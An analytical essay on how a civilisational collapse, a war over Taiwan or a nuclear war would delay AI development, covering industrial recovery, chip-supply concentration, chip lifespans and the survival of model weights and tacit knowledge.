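Much of Rodriguez's practical evidence comes from *The Knowledge*, by the scientist Lewis Dartnell, who supervised her research. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. Civilians in the Bosnian War made floating generators from car alternators. Some salvaged parts could save centuries of work. The first precise metal screws took 200 to 300 years of gradual improvement, but anyone who finds a good one in a ruined workshop can use it to cut more. Rodriguez also counts about 80,000 libraries in countries that have very dry regions and are unlikely to be involved in a nuclear war.

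The largest factor in Rodriguez's calculation, her view of institutions, has the least evidence behind it. She calls it very speculative, and without that row of the table her best case becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. Her final ranges also divide only the average waiting time and ignore random variation around it. Under her assumptions, an industrial revolution that takes 10,000 years on average has a one-in-twenty chance of taking at least 30,000. Even if survivors were three times as fast, that would be 10,000 years, well outside her range.

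One reader of the draft thought recovery would take about 200 years, with a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to rebuild industry by copying surviving diagrams and wreckage. The reader's view was that progress was slow the first time mainly because people had to work out what to invent. But by the time Rodriguez published the draft, more than two years after writing it, she had come to think lasting stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for many thousands of years.

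### Whether industrialisation was a lucky accident

Rodriguez puts the chance of eventual recovery between 97% and 99.99%. If industrialisation has a fixed chance of starting each year, it will eventually happen as long as people survive, so this is an estimate of how likely humanity is to avoid natural extinction until then.

In a 2019 talk, the philosopher Karim Jebari questioned whether survivors of a collapse would industrialise again. Many societies developed agriculture independently, but only one industrialised independently. China and Bengal had most of the conditions historians usually list for industrialisation, including capital-intensive manufacturing, but did not industrialise on their own. Jebari concluded that an industrial revolution depends on more factors than people assume, and that survivors might return to farming but advance no further.

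The contrast with agriculture is weaker than it looks. Early farmers in different parts of the world had thousands of years to make their discoveries before they heard of each other. British industrial methods spread abroad within decades, so no other country had time to invent them separately. We would therefore expect only one industrial revolution, whether it was likely or a fluke.

China and Bengal are harder to explain away. Some historians think growing markets were enough for industrialisation, and that Song China was unlucky to fall when it did. Others think industrialisation also needed cheap coal, colonies, high wages and a culture that rewarded invention. If the second group is right, the rarity of that combination explains why more than six centuries passed between the end of the Northern Song and Britain's industrial revolution.

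Another reply is that survivors would know which technologies were possible. The Song had no reason to expect electric motors, but people living among pylons and wrecked cars would know that such things had worked. Jehn gives the example of the wheelbarrow, which Europeans could have built long before they did if someone had thought of it. Rivalry would also push rulers to rebuild. A ruler who knew that guns and aircraft were possible, and suspected that a rival knew it too, would probably pay people to rebuild them. For the same reason, Rodriguez doubts that a revulsion against technology would last. Every group of survivors would have to share it indefinitely.

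But knowing that something is possible does not make it worth doing. Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes the objection that aqueducts are worthless without a society to maintain them. Roman concrete seems to be a similar case. Survivors need enough spare food to support full-time experimenters, and enough customers to make the results profitable. Jebari's argument is therefore most worrying if a collapse leaves only small, scattered groups, or lasts so long that nobody remembers what the ruins were for.

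### Coal, oil and scrap metal

Britain industrialised with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since extracted much of the most accessible coal, oil and ore. Lall (2015) reports in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* that Dartnell thinks the most easily drained crude oil has already gone. Survivors would also struggle to find sulphur in volcanic deposits, though they could make it from pyrite. Rock phosphate for fertiliser would be more expensive to extract.

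Coal would be less of a problem if the collapse happened soon. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in Wyoming, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Great Britain's output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so it needs no deep shafts. However, its owners use enormous machines to move the rock above the coal, and the coal is a poor grade for making the coke that blast furnaces use. The mine might also be exhausted if the collapse came many decades from now.

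Without fossil fuels, the main difficulty would be reaching the very high temperatures needed to make iron, cement and glass. Wind and water can drive generators, but in a passage in *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell says there are few good ways to get such heat except by burning something, though the fuel need not be a fossil one. Charcoal burns hotter than coal, and Brazil still uses it to smelt some of its iron. Early British ironmasters ran short of wood, but a few million survivors would have far more forest per head, particularly after trees had regrown on farmland. MacAskill nevertheless takes Dartnell's conclusion in *Could we reboot a modern civilisation without fossil fuels?* (2015) to be that rebooting would be difficult.

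One reader of Rodriguez's draft worried that costlier resources such as fuel could keep survivors poor, rather than just slow their recovery, by holding output growth below population growth. Before the industrial revolution, population growth usually absorbed any growth in output. If output grows 0.3% a year and population 0.5%, people get poorer even though the economy is expanding.

Metals would probably be easier to get than they were in 1750. People have already dug up and refined a huge quantity, and melting scrap takes much less skill and fuel than smelting ore. If 8 million survivors inherited the metal of 8 billion people, they would have a thousand times as much per head as people had before the collapse. Rust would destroy a lot of the thinner steel within a few generations, but even a tenth of the total would be ample. The exceptions are metals that manufacturers use in tiny amounts,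 such as the gallium and indium in electronics, which survivors could not easily separate from the rest.

Rodriguez guesses that leftover equipment matters more than lost resources, although her range of 0.5 to 1.5 also allows for the reverse. The guess is reasonable for a collapse in the near future. It becomes less reasonable the longer people keep burning coal before the collapse, because that leaves less for survivors, and the longer survivors take to start rebuilding, because the equipment decays.

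### What would count as recovery

MacAskill puts the chance that humanity would eventually regain today's level of technology at well over 95%, even if a catastrophe killed 99.9% of people. His reasons are much the same as Rodriguez's: machines and libraries would survive, some survivors would have essential skills, and societies have recovered from terrible losses before. His figure is a considered judgement rather than the output of a model, and it isn't independent support for Rodriguez's estimate, because he advised on her project. He also says recovery would be harder if people had already used up fossil fuels.

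"Eventually" allows thousands of years. A forecast of AI needs to know when, and the available estimates use different finishing lines.

| Estimate | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wand and Hoyer | Simple societies | Pre-industrial states | About 2,500 years |
| Jehn | Hunting and gathering | Today's richest countries | 3,400 to 8,500 years |
| Rodriguez, best case | Hunting and gathering | An industrial revolution | 100 to 3,700 years |
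| Rodriguez, pessimistic case | Hunting and gathering | An industrial revolution | 1,000 to 33,000 years |
| MacAskill | 8 million survivors | Today's technology | Not stated |

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* says that writers on the subject rarely define recovery, and proposes that a civilisation has recovered once it regains technology just short of what it would need to destroy itself. That would be roughly the world of 1945. On the original path, advanced AI comes at least 80 years after that point and more than two centuries after the start of industrialisation. Adding two centuries triples the shortest of Rodriguez's times but barely changes the longest.

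Progress in those two centuries also depended on population size. Britain had only about 7 million people in 1750, so 8 million survivors could in principle start an industrial revolution if most of them lived near each other and traded. But the world had about a billion people in 1800 and has more than 8 billion now, and modern electronics rely on customers and specialists from most of the world. Growing 1% a year, 8 million people would need nearly 500 years to become a billion. Generating enough electricity would be another obstacle. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced about 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. A one-gigawatt data centre running constantly would need about 175,000 such windmills.

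A society that had regained nuclear weapons but not yet AI could also collapse again. If the chance of collapse were 0.5% a year (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 33% if this stage lasted 80 years, and about 87% if scarce resources stretched it to 400. So a society can be very likely to regain industry but a good deal less likely to then reach advanced AI without another collapse.

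## How concentrated AI chips and data centres are, and how long rebuilding would take

Most catastrophes would leave far more industry intact than a collapse to farming would. But AI needs chips that very few factories can make, so even a regional war could interrupt its development for years. The length of the interruption would depend on how quickly other companies could replace those factories and how long existing chips kept working.

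### The stages of chip production

Nvidia designs most AI chips but owns no chip factories, so it pays the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. TSMC builds up the circuits in layers on silicon wafers, using lithography machines that print each layer's pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it, delivering a few dozen a year. ASML buys their mirrors from a single German supplier and other parts from hundreds of firms, so it could not easily keep making the machines without them.

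TSMC's fabs in Taiwan do nearly all of the most advanced fabrication and packaging, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%, based on production capacity in 2024. This figure is probably lower because it also counts fabs owned by Intel and Samsung, which make few AI chips. TSMC also earns 70% of all foundry revenue (foundries make chips that other firms design).

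An AI processor is little use without very fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. TSMC then joins the processor and the stacks of memory into one unit, in a last stage called advanced packaging. Losing any of these stages would halt the supply of finished chips, like the weakest link in Jones's chain.

### New fabs outside Taiwan

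TSMC chose a site for its first advanced American fab in 2020, and the fab began volume production in late 2024. TrendForce reports that its yield, the share of chips that work, now matches the yield in Taiwan. The fab uses a variant of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which is a few years old but still the company's best seller, with 33% of wafer revenue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The fab can therefore make chips that AI companies want.

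TSMC has raised its planned American investment from $12 billion to $265 billion, and its current plans include six fabs and two advanced packaging plants. Most of this is still to come. In 2026 the company was equipping its second American fab and building the next two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Work on the first packaging plant had barely started. If Taiwan's output stopped now, the American fab could keep making processors, but too few plants could package them.

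TSMC's first American fab took more than four years, even though the company had plenty of money, could buy any machines it needed and sent experienced staff from Taiwan. Later fabs may go up faster. TSMC built or converted nine fab phases a year in 2025 and 2026, up from an average of four. But that pace also relies on Taiwanese engineers and on ASML, so it is a poor guide to how fast anyone could build without them.

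Dependence on Taiwan should fall over the next few years. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) forecast that the United States would triple its fab capacity between 2022 and 2032, and that Europe and Japan would also have leading-edge fabs by then. It also forecast that companies would invest about $2.3 trillion in fabs worldwide between 2024 and 2032. A war in 2035 might therefore interrupt AI for less time than one in 2027.

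### Where the finished chips are

Most AI chips end up in the United States. Using customs records, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used public information on about 500 large AI systems and found that 75% of their total performance was in the United States and 15% in China in March 2025. This dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but the customs records broadly agree with it, which makes its figures more credible.

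Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. If a depression bankrupted a developer that rents its chips, the cloud company would still have them and could rent them to someone else.

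A catastrophe that destroyed or cut off all American data centres would remove 72% of the world's AI compute. The remaining 28% would be about as much as the whole world had 17 months earlier, assuming the stock multiplies by 2.5 each year, the rate at which sales of new AI compute have been rising.

Companies can replace data centres much faster than fabs. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got a system of 100,000 chips running in an existing building in about four months. The main difficulty now is getting enough electricity. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year, and they expect power to be the main limit on further growth. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* concludes that the time it takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. A depression might make power easier to get, because closing factories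 would free up electricity, but a nuclear war that damaged the grid would make it far harder.

### Three smaller shocks

The supply of computer hardware has survived several shocks that were much smaller than a global catastrophe. These shocks give some idea of who goes without in a shortage, and whether the industry returns to its old path.

In autumn 2011, floods stopped factories in Thailand that assembled about 40% of the world's hard drives. Shipments fell by nearly 30% in the last quarter of the year, and some drives more than doubled in price. Production recovered within about a year, but prices took around two years to return to their pre-flood level. Storage had been getting cheaper by very roughly 30% a year before the flood, so when prices returned to their old level, they were still about two years behind the earlier trend. Prices then fell more slowly than before, but the flood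 was probably not the main cause. Engineers were already finding it harder to fit more data on a disk, and mergers announced before the flood left only three manufacturers.

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2023 had more to do with demand. Carmakers cancelled orders when the pandemic began, and fabs gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When car sales picked up sooner than expected, the fabs had no spare capacity. Carmakers built millions fewer vehicles, and world car production only regained its 2019 level in 2023. Yet chip sales rose by about a quarter in 2021, and by 2023 many chipmakers had more stock than they could sell. Chip production as a whole therefore stayed on trend, even though some industries that buy chips fell behind.

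AI developers were not among those who lost the most. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. They fitted a single trend to the whole period, which would reflect a lasting slowdown but might not reveal a pause of a few months.

The third shock began at the end of February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz stopped, cutting off about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas and a third of its helium, which fabs use to cool wafers. Gas prices rose by about 70% in Europe and Asia but stayed stable in the United States, which produces more gas than it uses. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it gets 30 to 40% of its electricity from gas and relies on Qatar for rare gases. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*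 (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier.

AI chip production kept growing anyway. TSMC's revenue rose 12% between the first and second quarters, according to its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Higher prices can raise revenue, but growth in the computing power sold also shows no obvious break. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that growth at about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

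Chipmakers did well because they could outbid almost everyone else. In its article on the war, Epoch AI calculates that TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024 but spent less than 3% of its revenue on it. Electricity prices would have to rise more than tenfold to threaten its fabs. Asian chipmakers also switched to American helium (Yu 2026, *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*), so they now depend heavily on the US instead (Wang 2026, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*).

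The war did more damage to data centres in the Gulf. Iranian attacks disrupted some of Amazon's cloud services there, but the Middle East Institute thinks the Gulf states will stick to their AI plans. Epoch AI expected higher energy costs to stop some planned data centres in Europe and Asia. Any cancelled projects would not show up in the figures yet, because many were not due to open until 2027 or later.

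In all three cases, undamaged suppliers or lower-priority customers absorbed much of the loss. Chipmakers can outbid hospitals for helium when a third of the supply is missing, but that would work less well if nearly all of it were missing, and governments facing a famine might not allow it.

### What a war over Taiwan would cost

A war over Taiwan would be a much larger shock, because it would cut off the supply of chips and not just one of the materials used to make them. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a war between the United States and China over the island would cost $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output, about three times the fall in world output in 2020. Output would be 6.6% lower in the United States, 11% lower in China and 23% lower in South Korea.

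These figures come from a model of the damage caused by a chip shortage, lost trade and falling financial markets. Bloomberg Economics assumes that industries using chips cut production in proportion to the chips they lose. With China also halting its own exports, production outside China falls by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other products that use chips. The estimated loss would exceed 15% of world output if all of these industries stopped production. Bloomberg Economics also assumes that the war lasts a year, stays in the Asia-Pacific region and does not involve nuclear weapons.

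Estimates for a blockade vary more. Bloomberg Economics expects a year-long blockade to lower world output by 5.3%, whereas the Institute for Economics and Peace, in an estimate published by Vision of Humanity, expects 2.8%. The institute expects a larger fall in Taiwan's own output, nearly 40% compared with Bloomberg's 12.5%. The two groups seem to disagree about how far a chip shortage would spread through other countries' factories. Bloomberg's assumption that a factory stops when it lacks a chip is pessimistic, since firms can redesign products or save chips for their most profitable ones.

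China would not necessarily gain in AI from such a war. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US economy. China's own AI chips could not replace the lost supply for now, because Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### How long replacing Taiwan's output would take

Bloomberg Economics thinks that if a blockade ended with the fabs intact, exports could take months to restart, mainly because idle fabs need time to resume production. Stocks of chips for new products would have run out within weeks of the blockade starting.

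Estimates for a permanent loss vary widely. An optimistic one is that other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months. A pessimistic one, from 2022, is that world chip production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Erickson and Collins (2024) argue that the disruption could temporarily halt technological progress and slow economic growth for years, but they give no date for recovery.

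Twenty months seems too short to restore anything near full production. Nvidia could turn to Samsung or Intel, but it would first have to redesign its chips for their processes, which usually takes a year or more, and neither company has enough spare capacity to replace TSMC. A new fab took TSMC more than four years. Fifteen years now seems too long if the rest of the world is undamaged, because TSMC already has one American fab running and others on the way. I would guess that AI chip production would take about five to eight years to regain its old level. Even then, it would be far below the level it would have reached without the war.

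Recovering from a global catastrophe could take longer than rebuilding a single fab, because each industry would have to wait for another. Fabs need lithography machines, the makers of those machines need precision parts, and the parts suppliers need customers with money. ASML spent about two decades developing extreme ultraviolet lithography before fabs could use it for mass production. Engineers who still had the designs would need much less time, but probably more than the four years it takes to rebuild one fab.

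If ASML were lost but its older machines survived, chipmakers could probably still make AI chips, though fewer and worse ones. Chinese fabs have no access to ASML's best machines and use older ones, with poorer results. This is one reason Huawei's share of world output is small; another is its limited access to advanced memory.

### How long existing chips last

While production was stopped, AI developers would have to rely on the chips they already had. Sources disagree about how long these last. A Meta study of one of its AI models found that about 9% of chips failed per year, and some critics of the industry say AI chips realistically last only two or three years, according to SpaceDaily. Nvidia defends the usual accounting estimate of four to six years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* cites an unnamed Google architect who thought heavily used chips survive one to two years, or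 three at most.

The blogger Goedecke has collected evidence that AI chips can last longer than three years. Google has said that some of its AI chips are still fully in use after eight years. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100 chip, which came out in 2020. An anonymous commenter described a university cluster that had lost fewer than 20% of its chips in six years, or less than 4% a year. These are anecdotes, and companies have an interest in telling the favourable ones, but they are hard to reconcile with a maximum life of three years.

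Owners often retire chips that still work. Epoch AI found that, for the five modern chip types developers had stopped using to train the largest models, the median time from the chip's release to the last such model was 3.9 years. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that newer chips do more computing with the same electricity, so a data centre short of power can earn more by replacing working chips. If nobody could make new chips, owners would no longer have this reason to retire old ones.

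To see what a halt would do, let S be the stock of working chips, f the share that fails each year and R the number of replacements. Then

S next year = (1 − f) × S this year + R.

The table shows the share of the original compute still working. The first three columns assume that no new chips arrive. The last assumes that each year 9% of chips fail and factories produce replacements equal to 5% of the original stock.

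| Years after the halt | 4% fail a year | 9% fail a year | A third fail a year | 9% fail, some replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 91% | 67% | 96% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% | 44% | 92% |
| 3 | 88% | 75% | 30% | 89% |
| 5 | 82% | 62% | 13% | 83% |
| 10 | 66% | 39% | 2% | 73% |

The world had the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach nearly 40 million by January 2027. If production stopped then and 9% of the chips failed each year, the stock would take about ten years to shrink back to 15 million. If a third failed each year, it would take a little over two years.

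Keeping the stock steady would require few new chips. AI compute has grown 2.5 times a year, so chips made in the past year account for about 60% of the total. Replacing 9% of the stock would therefore take about 15% of the past year's production. A few surviving fabs might manage that, but they could not come close to the old rate of growth.

The calculation leaves out several important factors. Failure rates probably rise as chips age, so the estimates for later years may be too optimistic. But most of the stock would be less than a year old at the start, and operators could run chips more gently or take parts from broken servers. Data centres also need cooling, network equipment and power supplies, which wear out too. After a severe catastrophe, a lack of electricity or maintenance could idle far more chips than failures would.

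The length of the halt affects the total delay more than chip failures do. Suppose production stops for five years and the stock of chips then resumes growing 2.5-fold a year. By the delay formula, replacing the chips lost to a 9% annual failure rate adds only about six months to the five years. If a third of the chips fail each year, replacing them adds just over two years.

### Whether leading projects could continue

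The leading AI projects could keep growing even if chip production halted. Epoch AI notes that the top AI companies do not use most of the world's AI compute. The rest goes to uses such as serving other cloud customers, recommending videos and selecting advertisements. If a project used 10% of the world's AI compute (a hypothetical figure) and then acquired half of the rest, it would have 5.5 times as much as before, equivalent to almost two years of normal growth.

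OpenAI and Anthropic could take over the rest of the world's compute only once. The share left to take over is also shrinking, because the two companies have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole. If they came to use half of the world's compute within a few years, taking over the rest would only double what they had.

Concentrated ownership would make such a transfer easier, because a government that wanted AI for a war could get most of the world's compute by dealing with five American companies. It might equally use the chips for intelligence and weapons, leaving less for research. The cloud companies would also lose paying customers and would expect compensation.

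AI chip production is so concentrated that a single regional war could halt most of it, which is not true of steel or cars. But if the war left the United States largely undamaged, compute would probably grow more slowly for a long time, with the leading projects protected for the first year or two. Researchers could keep improving their algorithms on existing chips throughout.

The same protections would be much weaker in a nuclear war between the countries that make the chips and the countries that use them. There might be few intact data centres to take over, and a government could not buy the machines it lacked if nobody was making them. Rebuilding would then depend heavily on whether the engineers had survived, and on how much of their work others could learn from what they had written down.

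## Which knowledge of AI would survive

Anyone can read about how AI models work, but chipmakers keep much of their knowledge secret and have never written some of it down. A catastrophe would therefore threaten knowledge of how to make chips much more than knowledge of how models work.

| Kind of knowledge | Where it is | Copies or holders |
|---|---|---|
| Published ideas | Papers, textbooks and websites, some of them in print | Very many, all over the world |
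| Code | Online repositories, programmers' computers, companies' private servers | Many copies of public code, few of private code |
| Model weights | Data centres, and the disks of anyone who has downloaded a model | Many copies of downloadable models, probably few of the leading private ones |
| Tacit knowledge | The people who train models and make chips | Perhaps only dozens or hundreds for the rarest skills |

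A model's weights consist of individual numbers called parameters, and they take up little space for what the model can do. A model with a trillion parameters needs one or two terabytes and fits on a single hard disk. A model with 30 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each, needs about 15 gigabytes and fits on a memory stick.

### Whether the files would last

MacAskill expects a collapse to destroy most knowledge of AI unless people prepare for it. He worries mainly about alignment research, because losing it could make a later attempt at advanced AI more dangerous, but his reasons apply to nearly all digital records. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away without power, so consumer drives may start to lose data after a few years. Hard disks keep data for longer, but their moving parts decay, and after decades of disuse they often need work in a clean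 room before they can spin safely. Even a readable file is useless without a working computer and matching software. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and some programs run only after contacting the maker's servers to check a licence.

One reader replied that how long a single drive lasts matters little, because copying a file takes almost no effort. People die, but their DNA persists because they pass on copies of it.

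Suppose that 1,000 copies of a file exist, that a tenth of them become unreadable each year (an invented rate) and that nobody makes new ones. About five would be left after 50 years, and the chance that any survived a century would be only 3%. Starting with a million copies would postpone the loss by just 66 years. But if owners replaced each copy as it failed, the file could last indefinitely. Whether somebody keeps copying the file therefore matters more than how many copies exist at the start. Copying takes electricity and working drives in at least one place.

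MacAskill and the reader mostly disagree about how bad the collapse would be. MacAskill imagines power grids staying down for years or decades. The reader accepted that files would disappear if society could not make drives and computers for long enough, but thought only a very severe catastrophe would cause that.

The need for matching software is less of a problem for weights than for most files. A programmer who knew the model's design could write the few hundred lines of code needed to generate answers from the weights on whatever computer was available. A model with 30 billion parameters does roughly 60 billion calculations for each word or part of a word. A machine that did a billion calculations a second, far fewer than a modern phone, would take about a minute to produce each one, provided it could fetch the weights fast enough.

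Another reader suggested that working AI systems could help preserve themselves. They could run on surviving hardware for the first couple of decades and advise people on moving the weights to more durable media and keeping a few computers going. If 9% of chips failed each year, about 15% would still work after 20 years. The reader was thinking of superintelligent systems, though. Today's models would be less capable advisers and would depend on people to carry out the repairs.

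Putz, a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, thinks survivors would try hard to recover old knowledge. Historians would find it fascinating, and investors could make fortunes by learning in advance which technologies would work. This is a good reason to expect people to search libraries and decipher old disks. But a society might need a century to become rich enough for such a search, and data on solid-state drives would be unrecoverable by then because the charge that stored it would have leaked away decades earlier.

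### Downloadable models as surviving copies

Several developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes China's AI developers as a "heavily open-weight ecosystem". People can pass copies on, so nobody can count them, but they must be spread over many countries. The leading American companies keep their best models private, presumably on a limited number of secure servers. A nuclear war could plausibly destroy every copy of a private model, but would be very unlikely to destroy every copy of a popular downloadable one.

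The survivors would then have somewhat older AI. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models of any kind. METR's time horizons double every 3.6 months, so a model that is a year behind has a horizon about ten times shorter. That is a substantial gap, but a much smaller setback than losing AI altogether.

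People could also learn from a surviving model. It would have been trained on a large share of the published papers and code, and unlike a book, it could answer questions about them. But its answers would sometimes be wrong, and it could explain little about techniques that nobody had written down.

Survivors would also need less hardware than their predecessors did to reach a given level of performance. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

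Some of that decline came from cheaper chips, which would not help survivors who could not buy any. Roodman and Bye find that AI gets cheaper six times as fast as compute does. Measured in exponential rates, cheaper compute therefore explains about a sixth of the decline. The other five sixths, a fall of about 8.5-fold a year, come from better models and software and from changes in profit margins. If margins played no part, a tenth of today's chips running today's models could do about 85% as much work, at last year's standard, as all of today's chips running last year's models. A catastrophe that destroyed 90% of compute but no knowledge would therefore reduce AI's usefulness by far less than 90%.

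Other measures show much slower progress. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) calculates that prices adjusted for quality roughly halved each year over 2025 and 2026, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models generate much more text while reasoning. Earlier estimates of the price decline, collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025), range from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year. The estimates probably differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu uses prices for 3,208 models. The cheapest model is the better guide for survivors, who could choose whichever one needed the fewest chips. But benchmark scores are an imperfect measure of useful work, and the price of a given level of performance falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to less than fivefold a year two years later.

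All these figures measure the compute needed to run a model. If survivors lost the weights, they would have to train a new model, which takes far more compute. Knowing which methods work would save them a great deal of it, because they could skip the experiments that failed. However, developers often train small models on the output of larger ones, so survivors who had lost the large models might need more compute to make small ones.

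### Archives built to last

On 2 February 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, copied every active public project on the site. GitHub (2020) reports that its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes of data to 186 reels of film designed to last a thousand years. The reels are now in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic.

The archive should contain code for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but nothing from the nearly seven years since. It probably contains few model weights, because GitHub left out non-text files larger than 100 kilobytes, except from projects that at least 250 users had starred. Film could also hold weights, and a two-terabyte model would need 18 reels at the archive's average of about 113 gigabytes a reel.

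Most of the film carries compressed data in patterns like QR codes. Every reel has a guide in ordinary writing, but readers would still have to decode the patterns. According to the archive's guide, as quoted by IFLScience, this takes "considerable computation" and would be very tedious without computers. For readers without computers, GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes a "Tech Tree", a readable selection of works on computers and the technologies behind them. The finished vault also has the full text of Wikipedia. A farming society could learn from the Tech Tree what a computer was, but it couldn't read most of the code until it had built one.

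MacAskill suggests printing the main findings of alignment research on acid-free paper or microfilm, which can last for centuries and be read with at most a magnifying lens. This would be cheap, but it would preserve only what researchers have put into words.

### Whether practical skill would survive

Nuclear weapons provide the best historical test of how much knowledge is tacit. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996) argued that if nobody designed or made nuclear weapons for about two generations, the tacit knowledge might vanish. Later engineers would then have to reinvent the weapons, even if they had the original diagrams.

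In another reply to MacAskill, one reader thought that the most important algorithmic insights in AI would fit into a small book, if survivors were willing to do a lot of "grunt work" to apply them. In April 1943 the physicist Robert Serber gave new staff at the Los Alamos laboratory something very similar, a course of five lectures that set out the essential idea of the atomic bomb. The grunt work of building the first bomb took more than two years. Early plans for the laboratory provided for 43 people, but within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

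Countries that tried to copy the American atomic bomb were no faster than the Americans had been. A spy at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description in 1945, but Soviet scientists still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Britain took five years, although more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. A new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee had tried to write everything down in a classified textbook and found it impossible. In the late 1980s the United States had only about 50 to 70 experienced designers.

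MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that none of this is conclusive. The Soviet and British programmes also had to produce their own nuclear material, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. Many of the designers opposed a ban on testing, which gave them a reason to stress their own judgment. Four countries followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs, and three of them made that step faster than it had. Even a long gap would not return engineers to the starting point, because they would know that the weapon was possible and could draw on skills from related industries.

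Survivors who wanted to rebuild AI would have similar advantages. They would know that large neural networks work, so they could ignore most of the alternatives. They could also learn by trial and error much faster than bomb designers, because a programmer can test many ideas on a small model within hours. Public software contains a lot of practical know-how, and many thousands of people have trained models, although few have managed the largest training runs. AI methods therefore probably depend less on tacit knowledge than nuclear weapons do.

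Making chips is more like making nuclear weapons, because engineers have to practise the skills on physical processes, not on a laptop. Even TSMC sent experienced staff to its first advanced American fab. Money cannot easily replace such people. Iraq bought much of its nuclear equipment abroad, but a shortage of skilled staff still held its programme back. If the nuclear cases are a fair guide, a team with complete documents but no experienced engineers might need about as long as the original developers did, which was about two decades for extreme ultraviolet lithography.

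Skills can also fade while their holders are alive. Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* quotes the head of the American nuclear security agency, more than a decade after the country stopped testing, as saying that the remaining designers who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. But the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* points out that the laboratories trained a new generation with supercomputers and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. AI researchers who had lost most of their compute could do much the same by training small models, as long as someone still employed them. Organisations matter as well as individuals. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of unravelling a network of materials, skills and institutions. The German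 science departments that Waldinger studied had not recovered from losing their scientists almost 50 years later.

### How much each catastrophe would destroy

In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi expect textbook physics to survive "short of social catastrophe". Published AI research is probably as safe as textbook physics in the two milder cases below, and nearly as safe in the third.

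| Catastrophe | Published ideas and public code | Model weights | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional war that stops chip supply | Intact | Intact | Mostly intact, but chipmaking suffers if engineers die or cannot work |
| World depression | Intact | Intact, unless bankrupt companies discard private models | Fades if teams stay idle for a decade or more |
| Nuclear war or pandemic that kills 10 to 50% | Almost all survives, though some is hard to reach | Downloadable models survive; a nuclear war could destroy the leading private ones | Badly damaged where a few teams hold a skill |
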